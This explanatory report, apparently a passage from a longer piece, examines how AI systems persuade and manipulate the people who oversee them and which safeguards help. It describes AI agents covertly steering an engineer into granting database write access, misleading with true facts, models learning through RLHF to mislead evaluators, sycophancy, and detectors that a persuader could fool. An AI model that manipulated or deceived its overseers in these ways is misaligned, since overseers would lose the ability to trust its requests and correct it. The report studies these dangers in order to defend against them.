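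False alarms are harder to estimate, because Akbulut and colleagues did not test an AI without a hidden goal. An honest agent warning the engineer about lost data might also seem to appeal to fear. A high count of cues justifies a closer look at a model, but a low count is weak evidence that the model isn't influencing anyone.

### Misleading people and earning their trust

People's impressions of an AI can be as unreliable as a count of its cues. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The table shows results from the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards.

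| | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Share of claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Gave new information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Change in trust in generative AI (1–7) | +0.52 | +0.37 |

The AI that promoted conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much as the one that argued against them. People found the AI promoting the theories more informative and collaborative, and no more biased, although it made more than twice as many false claims. An overseer who relied on these impressions would have been more suspicious of the AI that argued against the theories.

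Costello and colleagues suggest that people found the promoting AI friendlier because they had chosen theories they half believed, so it agreed with them while the other AI challenged them. The ratings were similar in the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o. However, in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, the AI arguing against the theories got higher ratings, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

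#### Correcting the false claims

After the conversation in the first experiment, the researchers told people that the promoting AI had misled them, and another AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. People can evidently change their minds back when they learn what was wrong with an argument.

The correction may not have undone everything, though. People who had heard only the case against their theory ended up about 12 points below where they started, twice as far as those who received the correction. The comparison is a little unfair, because the correction only had to rebut particular claims. Costello and colleagues also measured belief immediately afterwards, so the sleeper effect had no time to appear.

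This kind of correction requires someone to know that the AI was misleading people and which of its claims were false. The researchers knew the AI was misleading people because they had arranged it, and they used software to check the claims. Nobody has warned the engineer about the weekly summaries, which contain no false claims to correct.

#### Misleading with true facts

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its attempts to promote conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points without that instruction. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect, although only 5.9% of all its claims under this instruction were false.

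Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. An AI can do it by emphasising suggestive facts or leaving out context. They warn that fact-checkers can't flag claims that are individually accurate, and that AI systems designed to detect deception may have the same difficulty. The engineer could check every sentence of the weekly summary and still not learn about the successful repairs.

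Telling the truth still made the misleading AI considerably less persuasive, while the AI arguing against conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive as before. So an alarm that catches false claims would take away some of a manipulator's influence, especially where the facts are mostly against its position. It would help less with the agent's permissions, because write access probably is useful for some repairs, so the agent would have plenty of true examples to choose from.

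In the fourth experiment, researchers asked newer models to mislead people, with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. After talking to an AI that argued against their theory, many more were willing to post against it on social media. The AI that promoted the theories had much less effect on what people would post. An overseer might similarly believe an agent's account before being willing to defend it to colleagues.

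Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Overseers probably use AI a lot, which may protect them unless it also makes them trust AI more.

### Influence that nobody intended

An AI can change people's minds without aiming to. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. One version of the AI had no instructions to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments did clearly worse.

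Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference in this study, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. This result may still be compatible with the British experiment, in which showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its effect, because the plausible range for the difference the warning made includes a reduction of about 6 points, more than half of the usual effect. An overseer who asks only whether an AI is trying to persuade them will miss influence that comes from the facts it happens to supply.

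#### Training on approval

Facts can at least inform people, but training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could produce a worse kind of unintended influence. If raters approve wrong answers that sound right, a model can learn to give more of them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models that are now very old. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more for being right. RLHF raised their approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the work's correctness. Evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers about the stories before one form of the training and 65% after it. They also approved more of the faulty programs.

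The researchers then tried a method that detects misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at identifying a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but no better than chance at detecting these unintended errors. A tool that detects deliberate deception may therefore be useless when neither the model nor anyone else intends to deceive.

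Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) identifies serious problems with the training set-up. The set-up cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The system that scored the answers during training had no access to the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

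When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they reran only one of the three training set-ups. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design.

The criticism is strong enough that the 2024 figures shouldn't be used to estimate what ordinary training does. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in released products trained on users' feedback. The incentive should be strongest where raters can't check the work. Even there, models may not always learn to mislead. The newer model didn't when the researchers shortened the stories again, though its accuracy barely rose above guessing.

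*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a later paper, is consistent with the original claim. Researchers trained models solely on how far they shifted people's beliefs, and misaligned behaviour such as fabrication rose substantially. The training rewarded any strategy that worked, honest or not. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, in which a model produces false statements by mistake, so an overseer who catches a false claim can't infer that the agent meant to deceive. More careful rewards and guidance reduced misaligned behaviour and also made the models more persuasive, so developers don't necessarily have to choose between the two goals.

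#### Agreeable answers

Approval can also reward sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that people approve flawed answers when those answers are sycophantic, assertive or long-winded. The ratings of Costello and colleagues' AI fit this, since people rated arguments more highly when they supported theories they already partly believed, and did not find the agreeable AI more biased.

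*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to equate emotional support with endorsing someone's beliefs. It describes reports of people who became delusional while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. Relatives who read the conversations found ordinary supportive language, which the users had taken as confirmation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) similarly reports that training for warmth makes models more sycophantic.

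Suppose the engineer suspects a faulty network connection, and the agent agrees and lists sensible reasons. The engineer may approve the wrong repair and rate the agent as helpful. The engineer would need to know whether the agent would have agreed just as readily with a different diagnosis. Asking about the agent's goals would reveal nothing, because it may not have any.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

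Influence that people don't notice can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

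The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points, making it roughly 10 to 20 times as effective, depending on the measure. This is the best evidence that staying hidden makes a persuader much less effective.

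Concealment itself might make a chatbot less persuasive, because it can't keep returning to the same subject or press an argument very hard without drawing attention. In the book-choice study, telling the chatbot to hide its intent removed about 60% of its extra influence. If concealment had weakened the political chatbot by the same proportion, it would still have shifted attitudes by roughly 0.15 standard deviations, more than four times the actual effect. The two studies are too different for an exact comparison, but concealment alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

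How often the subject came up may matter more. People use chatbots for recipes, work and homework, and many might go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If only one person in ten discussed it, and covert argument moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, the average across everyone would be 0.034, which is what the researchers found. In that case, covert argument would be almost as effective as open argument whenever it happened. Frequent conversations that had very little effect could produce the same average.

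Timing could also explain some of the difference. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of covert arguments from the first few weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The model's ability to persuade seems the least likely limit. If the same model held both kinds of conversation, it could change minds when it argued openly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, though the models outperformed standard campaign adverts overall. A more persuasive model might have more influence at each covert opportunity, but it couldn't make people bring up the subject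 more often without becoming more noticeable.

A slight slant may have no effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models that researchers told to argue for a side changed people's political positions, while models with only their natural slant had no detectable effect. Flat descriptions seemed to steer people away from unsponsored books, but people choosing between unfamiliar novels probably have weaker opinions than people discussing politics.

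These limits protect overseers less than they protect ordinary users. A covert persuader working with overseers wouldn't have to wait weeks for a suitable moment, because the engineer makes a decision about permissions whenever a repair needs more access, and a reviewer who asks an AI to help draft a permissions policy has already raised the subject. Engineers may also have few settled opinions about which repairs need write access.

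### Why persuasion looks weaker outside experiments

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of effective AI persuasion in politics or on social media. In the 2026 US midterms, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated adverts, but Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races.

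The reply rate is strong evidence that getting people's attention is difficult. The election result is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and most of the money went on adverts rather than conversations. Of the few voters who replied, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, far longer than a typical conversation in the experiments. So the chatbots may have persuaded the two or three voters in every thousand who talked to them that long.

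Tadepalli also points out that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a substantial audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and subtle operations would be harder to catch than clumsy ones. The absence of successful hidden operations from such reports is therefore limited evidence against them, though this doesn't mean they are common.

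Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers attention the main bottleneck. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Simon reports their estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign but much smaller than the results of one-to-one conversations suggest.

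However, experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) discusses a covert experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers' AI accounts posed as humans, including a trauma counsellor, and were more persuasive than about 98% of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the lies may not explain the gap. The forum's users had also asked for arguments, which again suggests that AI does best with people who are already paying attention.

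Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world. He guesses that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and attracting attention. This guess is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beat champion debaters in short text conversations. The gap between experimental results and visible effects does not arise simply because experiments measure opinions rather than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well.

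Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often people read and consider what an AI writes. Overseers read an AI's messages as part of their job, so even if campaign chatbots fail to attract replies, that is little reason to expect the engineer to resist persuasion by an agent.

Recruiters may be a better comparison for overseers than voters are. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Recruiters have to read the applications they receive, and applicants normally ask for a job, so a false application has the best chance if it looks like the others.

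## What protects overseers better than their own suspicion?

Training tries to make engineers better at spotting manipulation. Other safeguards arrange the work so that manipulation does less harm when engineers miss it. The table shows which of the four links each main option repairs and whether it depends on the overseer's suspicion.

| Safeguard | Link it mainly repairs | Must the overseer suspect something? |
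|---|---|---|
| Training | Noticing the sign and inferring the aim | Yes |
| Automated detector | Noticing the sign | No, but someone must act on the alarm |
| Routine checks of the work itself | Making a sign visible | No |
| Second reviewer for every risky request | Noticing the sign | No, though the second reviewer may have to |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Acting | No |
| Delay before irreversible steps | Acting | No |
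| Limits on what the AI may say | None, because they weaken the influence itself | No |

### Training people to resist

Much of the research on training concerns inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened argument or tactic so that they resist the full version later. A meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation and forewarning increased resistance by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. Inoculation worked about as well against arguments it hadn't mentioned as against those it had, but the protection weakened after about two weeks.

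These effects are about as large as the one Wood and Quinn found for warnings, so many engineers would still approve a manipulative request. They also measure only resistance, so an engineer who refused every request would get a perfect score.

#### More discerning or just more suspicious?

This problem matters most for the best-known modern form of inoculation, online games that teach people how misinformation works. In *Bad News*, for example, players play a producer of misinformation. Early studies usually compared how reliable people found news items before and after playing. Players rated false items as less reliable afterwards, but so would someone who had become suspicious of all news.

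*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. It measured how reliably people rated true items above false ones, which doesn't change if someone rates every item lower by the same amount. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve this ability and only made people more inclined to call any item false.

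*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports later experiments by four teams of psychology students in Canada. The 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and rated the tweets again. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, but across all four teams the game did not improve players' ability to tell them apart.

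The difference matters a lot when most requests are honest. Suppose training makes the monitor with a d′ of 1, who flags 5% of honest requests, half a standard deviation more suspicious. Out of 10,000 requests, ten of them manipulative, the monitor would catch an average of 4.4 manipulative requests instead of 2.6, but would wrongly flag about 1,260 honest ones instead of 500. If training raised the monitor's d′ by half a standard deviation instead, the monitor could catch just as many manipulative requests without any extra false alarms.

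Supporters of inoculation have replied with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments involving 37,025 people and measured participants' ability to tell misinformation from reliable information separately from their general suspicion. They found that inoculation games and videos both improved this ability without making people more suspicious overall.

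Stafford became somewhat more favourable to inoculation after reading this reply, but points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes it. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs, adding more of them wouldn't help. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

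Another analysis contradicts the reply. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments, with 30,530 participants in total, and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for accuracy improved their ability to tell the difference without making them stricter.

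The dispute is partly about measurement. Higham argues that even comparing average ratings of true and false items, as many studies do, can make discernment appear to improve when it hasn't. But Simchon and colleagues used an approach designed to avoid this error, so the error doesn't explain their result. It seems most likely that some training improves discernment, at least when the signs of misinformation are clear, and that much of it mainly makes people suspicious.

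Which of these happens may depend on what the training includes. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that exercises with feedback made the games more useful for telling true from false. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite other research, covering five studies and 7,286 people, in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

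A company training its engineers should therefore have them practise on honest requests as well as manipulative ones and tell them which they got wrong. It should judge the training by how often engineers miss manipulation and how often they see it in honest requests.

#### Training against AI persuaders

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a game could help people resist live AI persuasion. Players took the role of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn the most reward. They also saw how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

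Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and one helped them book a hotel while labeling some hotels "Featured". The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the untrained people would give in, about 37% of the trained ones would, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%.

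Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a real charity. This looks more like general resistance than discernment. The one hint of discernment was that, among the people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause than the control group did. But these groups were small, and the game may have changed who paid.

Participants met the agents soon after the training, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last for months of routine work. In *AI Watchdog*, a briefing before the conversation had no significant effect. Training may still be worth a company's time, but it would be unwise to let database security depend on it.

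### Software that looks for manipulation

A detector can read every message and isn't affected by boredom or guilt, but it is hard to specify what it should look for. Smith and colleagues eventually used flags taken from the chatbot's own plans, but they first tried to identify manipulative tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and a language model did the same.

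Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two people's labels had a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other. The model's labels had a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11 with theirs, which is barely better than chance.

The people's disagreement is as much of a problem as the model's failure, since developers need agreed examples to train a detector and test it. Shen and colleagues' trained readers also disagreed about tactics but agreed well on how far a chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive. A detector might do better at judging that broader question.

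*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested whether a detector could tell harmful AI assistants from harmless ones in conversations with simulated users. When the detector had to answer yes or no, it almost never flagged a harmless assistant, but it missed 73% of the harmful ones. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers counted even low scores as suspicious, it missed only 20%. Some of that improvement probably came from the lower threshold rather than a better ability to tell the assistants apart.

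The detector also gave lower scores to assistants that had planned their approach, even though the simulated users were more likely to follow their suggestions. The models were from an earlier generation and the users weren't real, so the exact rates mean little now. But it is a bad sign for any detector if it rates the more effective manipulators as less manipulative.

An imperfect detector can still help, as the live warnings in *AI Watchdog* did. But false alarms waste time and can also mislead people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty fact-checking aid turned people away from accurate information.

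#### Training detectors against persuaders

Developers could try to keep detectors up to date by training them against AI persuaders. One AI would try to convince people of both true and false claims. Another would work out which techniques the first used more often for false claims, and a detector would learn to recognize them. If developers repeated this with every new model, they might discover its techniques before it used them on an overseer. People could check a sample of the detector's alarms if they could understand the techniques.

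This is still only a proposal. One drawback is that a tested list of ways to mislead people would be useful to criminals, and perhaps to other AI systems that learned from it. Some techniques might also be too subtle for people to check, even after the detector pointed them out.

The company could also test an agent's stated reason instead of its language. Suppose the agent says it needs write access because a record is locked. The company could replay the repair on a test system where the record isn't locked. If the agent still asks for write access, it either had another reason or asks out of habit, and the engineer would want to know in both cases. The test works even if the request is polite, though an agent that could recognize the test system might behave differently there.

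#### Can a detector be persuaded?

A detector built on a language model has to read what the persuader wrote, so the persuader can try to influence it too. Researchers have begun to measure how easily language models persuade one another. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on using a third party to oversee conversations, cites one framework for this by Bozdag and colleagues. An argument that fooled one copy of a detector might fool every copy, whereas two engineers could react differently.

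A company can reduce this risk by limiting what the detector reads. If the detector receives the agent's actions and the database logs, but not the agent's explanations, the agent has less opportunity to argue. A simple rule that flags any request for new permissions leaves no such opportunity, because it doesn't interpret language. The rule would flag many honest requests, but someone ought to look at those anyway.

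### Procedures that don't need suspicion

#### Checking the work itself

Demir protected the open-source project by reading and running the code, and the agent's confident replies couldn't change what the code did. A check like this reveals a warning sign that the agent's messages may hide.

Whether people make such checks depends on how much effort they take. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answers reduced overreliance only if checking an answer took less effort than working it out alone. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Asking the agent for a fuller explanation could therefore make the engineer more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, unless the explanation points to something the engineer can check quickly.

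The company should also choose which check to run. An agent that chooses its own diagnostic can get write access on many repairs that don't need it, as in the example adapted from Kamenica and Gentzkow. If separate monitoring software ran one accurate test after every failed repair, the agent would lose that advantage, even if the engineer trusted it completely. This conclusion comes from the theoretical model, not an experiment, and it assumes the company has an accurate test that the agent can't tamper with.

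#### Deciding before reading the recommendation

Overseers can also form a judgement before they see what the AI recommends. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that requiring this, or delaying the AI's answer, reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations did. But when researchers tried three methods of this kind with 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, none reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations caused.

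Fixing the criteria in advance goes a step further. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) had people judge applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. People tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths an applicant of the expected gender had. The bias disappeared when they committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

An engineer could easily do something similar with a persuasive request, deciding that speed matters most because the agent has argued well for it. A rule written before the request arrives might allow write access only if the standard test shows that the agent can't finish the repair without it and a recent backup exists. The engineer would then have to check two facts instead of judging how convincing the agent's case is.

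The hiring experiments didn't involve an AI persuader, so this is an extrapolation. An agent that knows the criteria could also shape its request to meet them, which is a reason to base the criteria on facts the agent doesn't control. Some emergencies won't fit any rule written in advance.

#### A second reviewer who hasn't talked to the agent

A colleague who has not been in the conversation has more attention to spare for motives, as Campbell and Kirmani's observers did, and has no relationship with the agent to protect. If two reviewers each miss 40% of manipulative requests, and they make their mistakes independently, only 16% of those requests will get past both. But if the second reviewer trusts the first instead of checking, the figure stays at 40%.

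Human-factors research suggests that a second person doesn't automatically provide an independent check. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training on automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

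Those crews worked side by side with the same aid. A second reviewer might do better by recording a decision before hearing the engineer's opinion and by starting from the logs instead of the engineer's summary, which may repeat the agent's account in words that sound more trustworthy. These are reasonable inferences, but none of the AI persuasion experiments tested a second reviewer.

#### Delay before irreversible steps

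Delay can help people resist pressure as well as trickery. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, people felt less pressure to follow advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they could change their minds later. Security research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite found that people were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision when the software briefly blocked a risky action. Varying how repeated warnings look can also keep people noticing them for longer.

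The timing of a warning matters too. In brain-imaging research they also cite, people often disregarded security warnings that interrupted another task, but did so much less when the warnings came at a quieter moment. So an engineer in the middle of a repair may be the wrong person to warn, or at least it may be the wrong time to warn them.

A night's delay helps mainly by giving the engineer time to run tests or ask someone else. It won't do much to let the persuasion wear off, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. But waiting does harm if customers really are losing data. A company could let the engineer grant temporary access to a copy of the database immediately and require the delay only for changes that nobody can undo, so a false deadline would gain the agent very little.

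Under any of these procedures, an agent that can't satisfy a rule may claim that tonight is an exception, and the engineer may believe it for the same reasons as before. The rule protects the database much better if the access system enforces it and only someone other than the engineer can approve an exception.

### Changing the persuader

Developers can also make the AI less manipulative, which helps even if nobody is paying attention. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half, though it could still mislead people with true statements. The instruction has to come from someone who controls the system, and the system has to follow it, which an agent with a hidden aim might not do.

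Before releasing a model, developers can test how much it manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues developed the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. They distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever an AI tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. Testing both the model's language and the outcomes can catch failed attempts as well as influence that shows few signs in the language.

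Akbulut and colleagues couldn't test the outcomes that matter most, because it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm. They measured lower-stakes choices, such as what people did with a bonus payment. Results also varied between topics and countries, so they recommend testing a model in the settings where people will use it. By that standard, tests with members of the public discussing policy, investments and supplements provide little evidence about how a model would influence engineers approving database access.

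Developers also disagree about whether manipulation needs a formal threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added one to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

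Even a strict threshold for large-scale harm might not protect a single company, because a model well below that threshold could still persuade a tired engineer to approve a bad request.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only if the techniques cause significant harm or are likely to. It probably would not cover an agent that flattered an engineer into approving harmless but unnecessary access.

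The ban can deter companies from building manipulative systems, and regulators can punish those that build them anyway. It is less useful against a system that became manipulative during training without anyone noticing, because regulators can't enforce the ban until someone discovers the manipulation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a little, since it calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation themselves.

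Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or stop the system. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

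Most of Article 14 gives overseers the ability to act but leaves them to recognize when they should. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, however, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, whether or not either suspects a mistake. Police and border authorities have some exemptions from this rule. A payments company's maintenance agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the company would have to adopt a similar rule for itself.
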